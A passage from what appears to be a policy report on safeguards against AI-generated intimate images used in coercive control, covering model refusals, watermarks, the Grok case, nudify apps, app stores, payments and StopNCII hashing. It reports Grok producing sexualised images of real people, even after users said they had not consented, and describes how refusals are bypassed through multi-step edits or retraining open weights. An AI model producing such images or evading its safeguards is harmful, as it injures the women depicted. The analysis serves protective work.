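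Friction could also look more useful to women with controlling partners than it is. In an invented example, 100 men try to make a fake of a partner, 70 on impulse and 30 as part of a pattern of control. A check stops 42 of the impulsive men (60%) and 3 of the controlling men (10%). The company can truthfully report that it stopped 45 of the 100 attempts, but 27 of the 30 controlling men still get their picture. They make up almost half of the 55 men who succeed, compared with 30% of those who tried.

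The real percentages are unknown, and Ding and colleagues leave the ripple effects of such measures to future research. A company's count of refusals isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether refused users went to another app. In a better study, researchers would introduce a delay or check for some users before others, then ask a sample from both groups, in confidence, whether they had made the image by any other means within a month. They would also have to ask whom the picture showed and whether the user checked that person's phone, money or movements.

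Such a study would need about 200 controlling partners in each group to have the usual 80% chance of telling a check that stops 20% of them from one that stops 10%. Many would lie or decline to answer. Records from closed criminal cases could fill some of the gaps, since Wyss and colleagues note that making a fake can leave traces on the offender's devices and with the service he used. Those traces might show how long after a quarrel he started and how many tools he tried. But police files mainly cover men who persisted, so they would make friction look weaker than it is.

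If most partners refused by the check had still made no image a month later, including those who also monitored or threatened the woman, friction would deserve a much larger place among the safeguards. If the controlling men had switched to another tool the same night, the check would have had no effect on them, even if it had turned away many curious users.

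## Safeguards in the image model

A company that runs an image model can add refusals or delays for all its users at once, without needing the victim's phone, face or report. This is the main advantage of model-level safeguards for a woman who lives with her abuser. How well they work depends largely on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and is used through a website or app, so the provider can see each request and decline it. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, change and run at home, where its maker cannot see the requests.

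### Teaching a model less, and making it refuse

Image models learn to draw what their training pictures show, so a maker can begin by filtering sexual pictures out of the training data. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) mentions a 2019 undressing app that did not work on pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on women. Filtering is easiest for sexual images of children, since all of them are illegal and companies can check their data against databases of known images. A sexual picture of an adult doesn't show whether she agreed to it, so a filter can't remove only the abusive pictures. It can remove all nudity, but a maker who wants to serve artists may not want that. Filtering is also imperfect, and Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce sexual images of children afterwards.

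In concept removal, the maker adjusts a finished model's weights so that a request for nudity produces something harmless, such as a clothed figure, and tries to preserve the model's other abilities. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) mentions one such method, SafeGen, in its review of earlier work. Further training can restore a removed concept. This matters little for a hosted model, which only the provider can retrain, but a great deal for a model that anyone can download.

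Most users of a hosted model encounter safeguards as refused prompts. The provider can block certain words, have a second program judge the request, or train the model to decline. Judging each request separately is not enough. Fontana and colleagues studied public conversations and found that 75% of those that produced a synthetic intimate image combined two or more kinds of change, many of them minor changes to clothing or pose. They argue that a provider has to assess the whole conversation, including the images. Refusing prompts also doesn't work for nudify tools, because their users supply only a photograph, as Ding and Suresh point out.

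A provider can instead screen the photograph and refuse to make sexual changes to any picture that seems to show a real person. Software can detect a face, but it cannot tell whether the person consents, and sometimes it cannot tell whether the person is real. Three members of Fontana's team who labelled the same 200 conversations sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person. The safer rule is to refuse whenever the picture might show one. An exception for people who want to edit photographs of themselves would bring back the consent check, which a husband can force his wife to pass.

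Finally, a program can examine the finished picture before the user sees it. Fontana and colleagues did something similar retrospectively when they ran an open-source model over 50,041 conversations in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had made a picture. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as containing synthetic intimate images, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all 1,526, but it would also have refused 1,117 others, about 2.3% of the conversations without a confirmed synthetic intimate image. That seems an acceptable rate of mistaken refusals for an image editor.

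### Proof that a picture is fake

Some tools print a visible label on their pictures. Others add a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people can't see, or a provenance record, which is information attached to the file about the tool that made it and later edits. People need these marks because they often miss AI-generated images. In a Microsoft study cited in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), participants recognised such images only 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also explain that the marks work only if many institutions agree to add, keep and check them, and that current arrangements don't ensure this.

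Even a perfect mark identifying images as AI-generated would do little for most victims. When a husband shows his wife a fake on his phone, she already knows she never posed for it, and nobody else is there to be deceived. If he sends it to others, it can humiliate her even if they know it is fake. Ding and Suresh note that many abusive tools already label their output as fake, and that in one study of public attitudes, labelling sexual deepfakes as fictional did not make people think them less wrong. They quote a maker of such images who thought a woman could simply say "this has been faked", but Strahler's first victim knew the images of her were fake, and that did not protect her.

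Marks help more against a false story, such as an invented affair, because the story fails if her family learns that the picture is synthetic. But marking only some fakes makes the unmarked ones more convincing. In the earlier example, the brothers saw 30 real secret profiles and 18 fakes between them. If half the fakes carry a mark the brothers know how to check, nine brothers learn at once that the profile is false, but 30 of the 39 unmarked profiles are real. A brother who finds no mark should now be 77% sure that his sister made the profile, up from 63%. The nine women whose abusers used a tool that adds no mark are worse off than if nobody had marked anything. Anyone who builds a checking tool should make it display "no mark found" as an inconclusive result, never as "authentic".

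### The five questions

All these safeguards except the marks work by stopping the picture from being made. None of them stops a man who only claims to have a picture or who already has a real one.

| Safeguard | Does it rely on her phone, presence or report? | Could he turn it against her? | Verdict, hosted model | Verdict, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | No | Hardly | Slows | Slows, until someone retrains the model |
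| Concept removal | No | Hardly | Slows | Slows, until someone retrains the model |
| Refused prompts | No | Hardly | Slows | No effect on a copy without them |
| Screened photographs | Only if people may edit pictures of themselves | Yes, if that exception exists | Slows | No effect on a copy without it |
| Output check | No | Hardly | Slows | No effect on a copy without it |
| Watermark or provenance record | Yes, someone has to look for it | Yes, by presenting a missing mark as proof | Repairs, for false stories only | No effect if the tool adds none |

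No safeguard in the table is rated "prevents", because an abusive partner can always switch to another tool. He doesn't need to retrain a model himself, since other people have already published retrained ones.

A hosted provider can also keep records of who requested which images, so it can act against users as well as block requests. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users obtained the 1,526 confirmed images, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them, so suspending a handful of accounts would have prevented a noticeable share. In July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children that he had made with it (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). But the records identify an account, not the person using it. If a husband makes the picture on his wife's account, she will appear in the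 provider's records to have made a sexual picture of herself. Police and courts should treat such a record as cautiously as a selfie she was forced to take.

### Open weights and the sites that share them

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Zhang and colleagues write that fairly light further training can weaken or remove a model's refusals, and that the provider's rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to a copy on someone's own machine. The maker therefore can't refuse a request or record what the user did, and investigators have only the traces that remain on the abuser's own devices.

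Ding and Suresh argue that official guidance has not caught up with this. They compared a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on reducing the risks of synthetic content with the tools people use to make fake nudes of adults, among them face-swapping programs and nearly 200 nudify services. They found three weaknesses:

- The guidance relies heavily on transparency, though a picture that everyone knows is fake still does harm.
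- It treats images of adults and children together, though its best-developed methods depend on databases that exist only for children.
- Its measures for adult images, such as blocking keywords, suit large commercial models that take written prompts.

The last point depends on the assumption that the technology is sound and only some of its users are malicious. That is fair for a general image editor, but a program whose only purpose is to undress people has no harmless use for a filter to protect, and its developer has no reason to install one. Ding and Suresh's April 2025 paper is a short critique of one official report and includes no test of any safeguard, but the distinction still holds.

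People can also adapt an open-weight model to one subject, such as a person's face, using a small set of pictures. This produces a small file that works alongside the original model. Ding and colleagues report tens of thousands of variants of open-weight image models designed to make synthetic intimate images, predominantly of women, and say that people are now adapting video models in the same way. A 2025 study by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, found many models for making non-consensual images on two large sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. These figures cover only published models. A husband who adapted a model to his wife's face would have no reason to upload it, so the counts are useful evidence of supply but provide almost no evidence about use by partners.

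When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users copied thousands of them to other sites. A site can enforce such a rule on its own pages fairly well, because the listing for a variant made to show one person usually identifies that person. Variants that make a model better at nudity are much harder to police, because they target nobody until a user adds a photograph. Some rules also have no technical enforcement. Ding and Suresh describe a face-swapping project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that has a zero-tolerance policy on sexual content but nothing in the software to prevent it. Since copies survive on other sites, deleting a listing mainly makes a model harder for newcomers to find. That has some value against a man who has just quarrelled with his wife and knows nothing about AI, though he is more likely to look for a nudify service that does the technical work for him.

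### Grok as a test

Grok is an example of a mainstream hosted model that allowed such requests. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Virginia says that all users received Grok's image generation and editing features in December 2025. xAI, the Musk-controlled company that has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, had marketed Grok as willing to answer questions that other systems reject. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) recounts how, from late December, users realised they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Fontana and colleagues note that a person previously had to find a capable tool, obtain a photograph, make the picture in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply to a woman's photograph did all of this.

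Researchers estimated the volume in different ways. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women. *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited research that put output at well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour at one point. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, estimated millions over the weeks after the launch. The last two figures are compatible, since 6,000 an hour would produce about two million images in a fortnight if the rate lasted that long. None of the three figures counts only abusive images, because "minimal attire" and "sexualised" include swimwear, and some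 people will have been editing pictures of themselves.

On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, which Virginia argues "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop people editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Unlike the subscriber limit, these measures were a model-layer safeguard of the kind described above, a screen on photographs of real people.

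Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok, chosen roughly at random. About 3% of the conversations in which Grok made a picture included a synthetic intimate image that a user had explicitly requested. In almost all of these, the user referred to the person shown as someone else, though the researchers could not establish consent in any individual case. The true share may be a little higher, because their detector appears to have missed about one of the 100 cleared conversations they checked. If it missed 1% of all the conversations it cleared, the share would be about 4%, although a single miss cannot establish the rate.

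The size of any improvement is unknown, because the 53% and 3% figures come from studies that counted different things and Fontana and colleagues have no earlier baseline of their own. Dufresne said in June that the number of images had fallen, so the restrictions probably helped, but they did not end the problem. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit AI-generated material that remained on the platform. The company says it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police.

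Private use matters more than public replies in coercive control, because a man who wants to show a picture only to his wife has no reason to request it in front of strangers. Fontana and colleagues could not see private use. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after the January changes. Fontana and colleagues did find that private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, but this is a rough estimate because the model that sorted targets by public role was right only 52% of the time. Nobody knows how many targets were partners of the person asking.

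### What regulators have decided

On 11 June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without adequate safeguards. He recommended suspending the tool until those safeguards were in place, but the companies refused. He has no power to fine them or order them to comply.

In Britain, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures X had announced but kept the case open. Ofcom's October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reported that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse, and had made no finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*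 reported that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover images generated that way. That gap would include a fake that a husband makes in a private session and shows only to his wife.

The European Commission opened its own case in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. She doubts that the EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect the same week, will achieve more than enforcing the Digital Services Act would. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for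 most of 2025, and neither law can do much if staff do not have time to build safeguards.

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, announcing temporary bans in January. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection law. Virginia accuses them of removing standard safeguards to win users and of misleading the public about the January changes. It is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. No court has ruled on these claims.

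### Casual users and determined partners

Grok is the best argument for safeguards in mainstream models. Open-weight models and nudify services were available throughout 2025 to anyone who looked for them, but people still made sexualised images in enormous numbers once Grok, which they already had on their phones, would do it on request. Many of them had evidently been unwilling to look for those other tools. This fits the mostly casual motives that makers of such images gave Umbach and colleagues. A refusal may also be enough to stop some husbands in the middle of a quarrel.

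The case against safeguards in the image model is that the men victims have most reason to fear could get around them. Strahler, for example, could have switched to another of his many tools. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro of three forums where people make these images, which found that a new American law aimed at them did not suppress the activity. The members of such forums are a committed minority, and a controlling husband may be less skilled than they are, but he needs only one of them to have built a service he can use.

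After Grok, a victim also has good reason to think that some well-known tool will make the picture, whatever any one provider now promises. She may therefore still find his threat credible even where refusals work well.

The evidence supports refusing all sexual changes to photographs of real people in hosted models, even when the user claims to be the person shown. This inconveniences some adults, but it will probably stop many people who would have made a fake on a whim. Nobody has measured how many of those people are controlling partners, so a provider cannot honestly tell a victim that its refusals make her safer. Makers of open-weight models have to act before release. Filtering the training data is their most useful step because it makes it hardest for a later user to get sexual images from the model.

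## Safeguards in apps, app stores, advertising and payment

If a mainstream image model refuses an abusive husband's request for a sexual image of his wife, he can look for a nudify service. Developers typically build these services on open-weight models and make money by accepting such requests. But they depend on other companies to show their advertisements, sign customers in, take payments and keep their sites online, and any of those companies could stop doing so.

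### How a nudify service finds and charges customers

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) is the fullest survey of this trade. It was published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and abuse. In March 2026 the institute's researchers found 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. They estimate that the sites had about 40 million visitors a month in total, though someone who used three sites was probably counted three times. Similar tools are available as phone apps in the ordinary app stores and as bots on the messaging service Telegram, where an automated account returns the picture in a chat. The researchers found at least 36 such bots.

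Just over half the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went directly to the address. A quarter came from search engines, 16% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. The advertising figure understates the effect of advertising, because someone who first clicked on an advertisement may go directly to the site next time. Between April and July 2025, Facebook and Instagram carried more than 600 copies of one nudify advertisement aimed at British users. Meta, which owns both, announced measures against such apps in June, so some copies may predate the announcement. Much of the other promotion comes from users, who earn free images or a commission for bringing in new customers.

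In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 nudification sites screen by screen in July 2024, without uploading any pictures. Twelve let customers sign in with a Google account, and a few accepted Discord, Apple or X accounts. Four did not require a login to make an image. Seventeen took cryptocurrency, eight PayPal and seven credit cards. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average.

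Payment has since become harder to trace. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined in detail 28 of the sites it studied and found that card payments passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank may not see what its customer is buying. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's store. Both companies ban nudify apps, but their payment systems help fund nudify services on Telegram.

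A few companies support many of the 181 sites. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, serves 58% of them, and the hosting company Vercel serves another 16%. The registrar Namecheap handles 36% of the addresses. The researchers saw no sign that these companies know what they are supporting. They also found at least 12 groups of sites that apparently share an operator. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold access to their image model so that others could open their own sites. Closing a website therefore doesn't always shut down the service behind it.

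### Whom the services are for

*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 of those 20 sites specialised in undressing women, and two addressed the customer with phrases such as "your girlfriend". Half said somewhere that the customer needs the consent of the person pictured, but none checked whether the customer had it.

Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, studied 29 undressing apps, and Bernard (2025) summarises her findings in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*. All 29 could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Twenty-six had a free trial or free tier, and about two-thirds rewarded customers for recruiting others. Williams started with 101 candidates and excluded, among others, those without an adults-only rule, so the whole market is probably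 worse.

Two of her findings matter particularly to a woman whose partner has used such an app. Almost half the apps had some procedure for removing an image, but to use it the woman would have to know which app her partner used. Most privacy policies promised customers that the app would store their images only briefly or delete them after download. Deletion protects the partner and may destroy the best evidence that he made the image.

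Evidence about partners is sparse. Among about 110,000 online posts about such images, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 45 that referred to "my girlfriend" as the target and 30 that referred to "my ex". These posts show that some men use the tools on partners, but not how many do.

### Face-swap apps that never mention nudity

Many apps that can make a fake nude are marketed as something else. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched Apple's and Google's stores for apps that put one person's face on another's body, and found 420 candidates. They could test only 155. Of the rest, 82 had no face-swap function, 50 allowed swaps only into pictures supplied by the developer, and others were no longer in the store, crashed or worked only on video.

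A researcher installed each of the 155 apps, paid if necessary, and tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body using only the app's ordinary screens, as an abusive partner would. All the pictures were AI-generated, so the test harmed no real person. The four pairs of pictures showed a man and a woman with lighter skin and a man and a woman with darker skin.

All four attempts succeeded in 109 apps (70%). Another 16 apps made some of the four images but not all, and 30 refused them all. In half of the 16 inconsistent apps, the filter failed only on a picture of a darker-skinned person. A developer who tests a filter only on light-skinned people could therefore release one that fails to protect darker-skinned women.

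Promises in the terms of service made no measurable difference. The researchers could find terms for only 106 of the 155 apps. Of the 109 apps that made every fake nude, 27 had terms requiring the consent of the people pictured and 36 had terms banning sexually explicit material. None of the store descriptions mentioned nudity, and popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, so a store has to test an app to find out whether it makes fake nudes.

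The failure rate was 80% on iPhones and 59% on Android. The gap may exist because Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no equivalent rule. The researchers used only one search phrase, tested only still pictures, and could not rule out that some filters treat AI-generated photographs differently from real ones.

Because 70% of the tested apps had no effective filter, a husband picking among them at random would have a 91% chance of finding an unfiltered one within two attempts. If Apple and Google cut that share to 20%, his chance would fall to 36% within two attempts but would still be 89% within ten. Stores would have to cut the share further to stop a determined man.

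### What Apple and Google removed

The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, tested Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. It published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October. Each time, testers uploaded AI-generated photographs of clothed women and tried to use the apps to undress the women.

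| Report | How the group searched | Apps it found | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Explicit search terms and a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 55 on Google's store and 47 on Apple's, with 38 on both | Google removed 31. Apple said it removed 28, though the group counted 27 |
| April | Top ten results for seven terms | 20 on Google's store and 18 on Apple's | Google removed 7 and Apple 15 |
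| October | Top 15 results for 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | Google suspended violating apps and restricted searches. Apple tightened its rules |

The counts cannot be read as a trend. The January and April totals include apps that would only put a woman in a bikini, and the October search was wider, with terms as general as photo editing. That wider search explains why the apps' combined downloads rose from 483 million in the April report to 5.5 billion in October's. Most of those downloads probably have nothing to do with fake nudes.

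The same caution applies to the $3.9 billion that the 135 apps earned. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives this as Apple's and Google's revenue, but it is the apps' revenue. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share is at most about $1.2 billion, and much of that came from customers editing ordinary photos.

Exposure led to some changes. When the Tech Transparency Project retested two of its January apps in April, neither still produced nude images, but both still produced bikini images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches in June found none.

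But some developers stopped using the words. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that pose as innocent tools and reveal a deepfake function only after installation. Apple removed 19 apps from the network, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). In October Apple had explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. Sherman, a campaigner at the women's group UltraViolet, points out that Apple's earlier rules already prohibited nudify apps.

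The October testers also noticed that apps the companies had removed from their stores still worked on phones that already had them. Removal can therefore stop a man from finding an app in the store, but not from using one he has already installed.

### Six controls and the five questions

Like safeguards in the image model, the controls in the table don't require access to the victim's phone, an image of the victim's face or a report from the victim. They don't help if the abusive partner already has the picture or only pretends to have one.

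| Control | What it interrupts | Could he turn it against her? | How easily can he switch? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store review | Finding and installing an app | Hardly | Easily, while other apps and websites work | Slows |
| Ad bans | Learning that such a service exists | Hardly | He needs no advertisement if he searches | Slows a man who was not looking, no effect on one who was |
| Payment refusal | Buying images, and the service's income | Yes, if he pays with her card | Easily, while services offer free images or take other payment | Slows |
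| Sign-in withdrawal | Registering with a familiar account | Hardly | Very easily, since many sites accept any email address | No effect |
| Web-host removal | All use of the service | Hardly | Easily, unless several hosts act together | Slows |
| Limits on uploads | Making the image | Only if the app accepts proof of "consent" | Easily, while other apps have no limits | Slows |

*Store review* has to continue after a store approves an app, because developers can add or reveal a function later. If a store retested a random tenth of its image apps every month, and each retest found any hidden function, an app that makes fake nudes would still have a 53% chance of going undetected for six months. If the store retested a quarter of them, the chance would fall to 18%. Daffalla and colleagues recommend this kind of regular testing, and they want lawmakers to protect testers from prosecution for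 using AI-generated nudes.

*Ad bans* are cheap and probably do the most good with men who had not planned to make such images. A husband who sees an advertisement for an undressing app on the evening of a quarrel may use it, though he would never have searched for one. Platforms could also check unpaid promotion. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that social media sent 5.8 million visits to the ten busiest undressing sites over three months, with YouTube and X sending the most.

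*Payment refusal* hurts a service much more than it hurts any one customer. A controlling husband may need only one picture, and the first is often free. The free nudes that Gibson and colleagues saw advertised were blurred or had a large watermark, but a blurred picture of his wife may be enough to frighten her. A card company that cuts off a service may still protect her by making it unprofitable, unless the service can move its customers to cryptocurrency. If he has already paid with her card, her bank statement will suggest that she was the customer, and an adviser should be ready to explain the charge to a court or a sceptical relative.

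*Sign-in withdrawal* removes the reassurance of a familiar logo but does little else. It can also slightly hinder the police, because a Google login ties a customer to a real account, which may later be more useful to them than a throwaway email address.

*Web-host removal* is the most promising control outside the app. At least 81 of the 155 face-swap apps process pictures on remote servers, so a host that shuts those servers down also disables the copies on people's phones. About three-quarters of the 181 websites depend on Cloudflare or Vercel. But operators can move to another provider quickly, and several keep spare sites. On Telegram, some operators tell users in advance where to go if the company removes a bot. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concludes that providers would have to act together and keep doing so.

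A developer can *limit uploads* by rejecting nude pictures, or by letting customers upload only a face and choose the body from the developer's own pictures. Daffalla and colleagues found no nude pictures in the 50 apps that worked the second way, though 22 offered sexually suggestive ones. These apps don't need to recognise anyone or ask for consent. If an app instead accepts any face whose owner takes a live selfie, an abusive partner could force the victim to take one.

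### What happens to the customers afterwards

No study seems to have published traffic figures for nudify sites from before and after a removal, an advertising ban or a payment cut-off. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 services in one month, against about 40 million for 181 sites in the new mapping. The researchers compiled their lists differently, so comparing these totals can't reliably show whether traffic grew or whether enforcement affected it.

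The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison concerns Grok. Requests on X for it to change a woman's clothing or appearance peaked around the New Year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 33,000 in February, when Grok appeared to be refusing them, and over 15,000 in March. People evidently made fewer requests once these stopped working, but press attention was also fading, and some people may have switched to a nudify service.

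Tracking visits to the same sites every month would help to settle whether removing some sites puts customers off or moves them to others. If a host removed ten sites with five million monthly visits between them, and visits to the remaining sites then rose by four million, about a fifth of the customers would have gone away. A rise of only one million would mean that the removal had put off most of them. Site traffic cannot show whether the people who left were controlling partners, but hosts and payment firms could at least use it to learn whether their refusals achieve anything.

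### The law on supplying the tools

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to provide nudification tools. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but that doesn't by itself bring the offence into force. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue gives no start date, so anyone relying on the offence would need to check the commencement regulations first. The Online Safety Act barely covers app stores because it treats them as ancillary services, which, unlike social networks and search engines, do not have to assess the risk of illegal content.

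The EU has gone further by banning AI nudification tools, in an addition to the AI Act that took effect in the first week of December 2026. The provisional version, as Daffalla and colleagues described it in May, covered both apps built to undress people and general image apps without safeguards against such use. If regulators enforce the provision on general image apps, it would apply to the face-swap apps that failed the audit. It is too early for evidence of the ban's effect.

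American law is more scattered. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from most liability for what their users do. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act applies only to platforms that let users share content. Daffalla and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't cover app stores, which distribute programs, or the face-swap apps they tested, which give the picture to the user without publishing it. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudify apps in April 2026, but the ban may be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

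In August 2025, according to Sherman, 47 attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies demanding action. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were on Apple's store and five on Google's (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*). Apple soon removed several (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

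Pressing the intermediaries makes sense because the developers are hard to reach. Only three of the 70 Android face-swap apps in the audit had developers based in the United States. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found one busy nudify site registered in both England and Belize, with terms of service governed by Estonian law. A prosecutor in London or Minneapolis may never get to question the site's owner but can write to the companies that deliver its pages.

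### Photo editors and face-swap apps with lawful uses

Developers object that such rules would also cover ordinary software, which is true of any law that bans the capability itself. The technique that replaces a dress with a naked body can also remove a stranger from a wedding photograph, and most people who swap faces do it for harmless reasons, such as a birthday joke for a friend.

Thirty apps in the audit offered face swaps but refused every test request for a nude, so a developer can block fake nudes and still offer face swaps. A store or a legislator can therefore require a working filter without otherwise restricting the app. Adding a filter can be quick. When the Tech Transparency Project told a Polish developer in January that its dressing-up app made nudes, the developer released a stronger filter for Android before the group published its report, though it said the iPhone version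 would take longer.

Filters will sometimes reject a picture of a swimmer, a bodybuilder or a painting, though for most people that is a minor inconvenience. A company could make an exception for adults editing nude pictures of themselves by checking identity documents and faces, as some pornography platforms do, but that would be another consent check.

Deciding what the filter should block is harder. One company defended its app for producing a bikini picture on request, telling testers that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition." That is a reasonable standard for a general-purpose app, but a controlling husband chooses the picture that will do most harm among the people his wife depends on. In a family that expects her to dress modestly, a fake photograph of her in a bikini beside another man could harm her as much as a nude would elsewhere, and software that detects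 nudity would not block it.

The stricter rule would be to refuse any edit that undresses a real person, even partly. That would block some harmless uses, including clothes shops' tools for trying on swimwear. For an app that accepts photographs of anyone, that loss seems acceptable, and a shop could instead show the clothes on a model of the customer's size. App stores, hosting companies and payment firms have little reason to keep serving an app whose only function is to undress people.

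## Safeguards where images are stored and shared

Once an abusive partner has a fake image, app stores and payment firms can do nothing about it. Companies that store or carry images can still act if he uses their services. They can block uploads that match a list of known abusive images and remove pictures that people report.

### How StopNCII fingerprints a picture

Hash-matching compares a short digital fingerprint of an image, its hash, with a list of fingerprints of known abusive images. A leading list for images of adults belongs to StopNCII, a tool that Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) *How StopNCII.org Works*, *How StopNCII.org Works* being the tool's own guide, sets out four steps:

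1. The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer.
2. The tool computes the hash on that device and sends only the hash to StopNCII.
3. She receives a case number, which she needs together with a PIN to check the case later.
4. Participating platforms look for matches and remove those that break their rules on intimate image abuse.

StopNCII accepts synthetic images, according to its *FAQ*, and a victim can delete the picture from her device once its hash has been created. Nobody else sees the picture unless someone uploads a match to a platform, which then reviews the upload.

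StopNCII uses the PhotoDNA and PDQ algorithms for photographs. PDQ turns the picture grey, then shrinks and blurs it onto a grid of 64 by 64 points, which removes fine detail. It then measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each one below. Meta, which published PDQ, calls the result a 256-bit signature. The recommended rule is to treat two pictures as a match if their signatures differ in 31 bits or fewer.

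In a hypothetical example, a man emails his former wife a fake nude of her, and she makes a digital fingerprint of it. The table shows what might happen when he uploads something to a participating platform.

| What he uploads | Bits that differ, of 256 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture, resized | 4 | Match |
| The same picture, heavily cropped | 80 | No match |
| A new fake made from another photograph of her | 126 | No match |

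Resizing hardly changes the broad pattern of light and dark. The new fake shows the same woman, but PDQ does not recognise faces, so it treats the fake as an unrelated picture. The signatures of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, or about 128. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation would be 8 bits, and the limit of 31 would be twelve standard deviations below the average. Real pictures have more in common than that assumes, so false matches are more likely than this calculation suggests. A second fake made from the same photograph, with the same pose and background, could differ from the first in fewer bits and might occasionally match it.

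StopNCII warns that cropping an image, adding a filter or trimming a video can prevent a match. For videos it uses MD5, which finds only exact copies of a file. A platform could catch more edited photographs by allowing more bits to differ between two hashes, but it would also flag more innocent photographs. Ofcom's technical report *Perceptual hashing technology* describes both kinds of error.

### When the victim has no copy

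A victim can use StopNCII only if she has a copy of the picture. If her husband shows her a fake on his phone but doesn't send it, she has no file to fingerprint. The same is true if he keeps the fake secret or only pretends to have one. If he sends her the picture as a threat, she can use that copy to block it, so the tool works best against an abuser who doesn't know about it.

She also has to be the person shown. The mothers whom Strahler threatened had received fakes of their daughters, but StopNCII would not have accepted a hash from the mothers. Each mother would have had to tell her daughter about the picture and send it to her so that the daughter could submit the hash.

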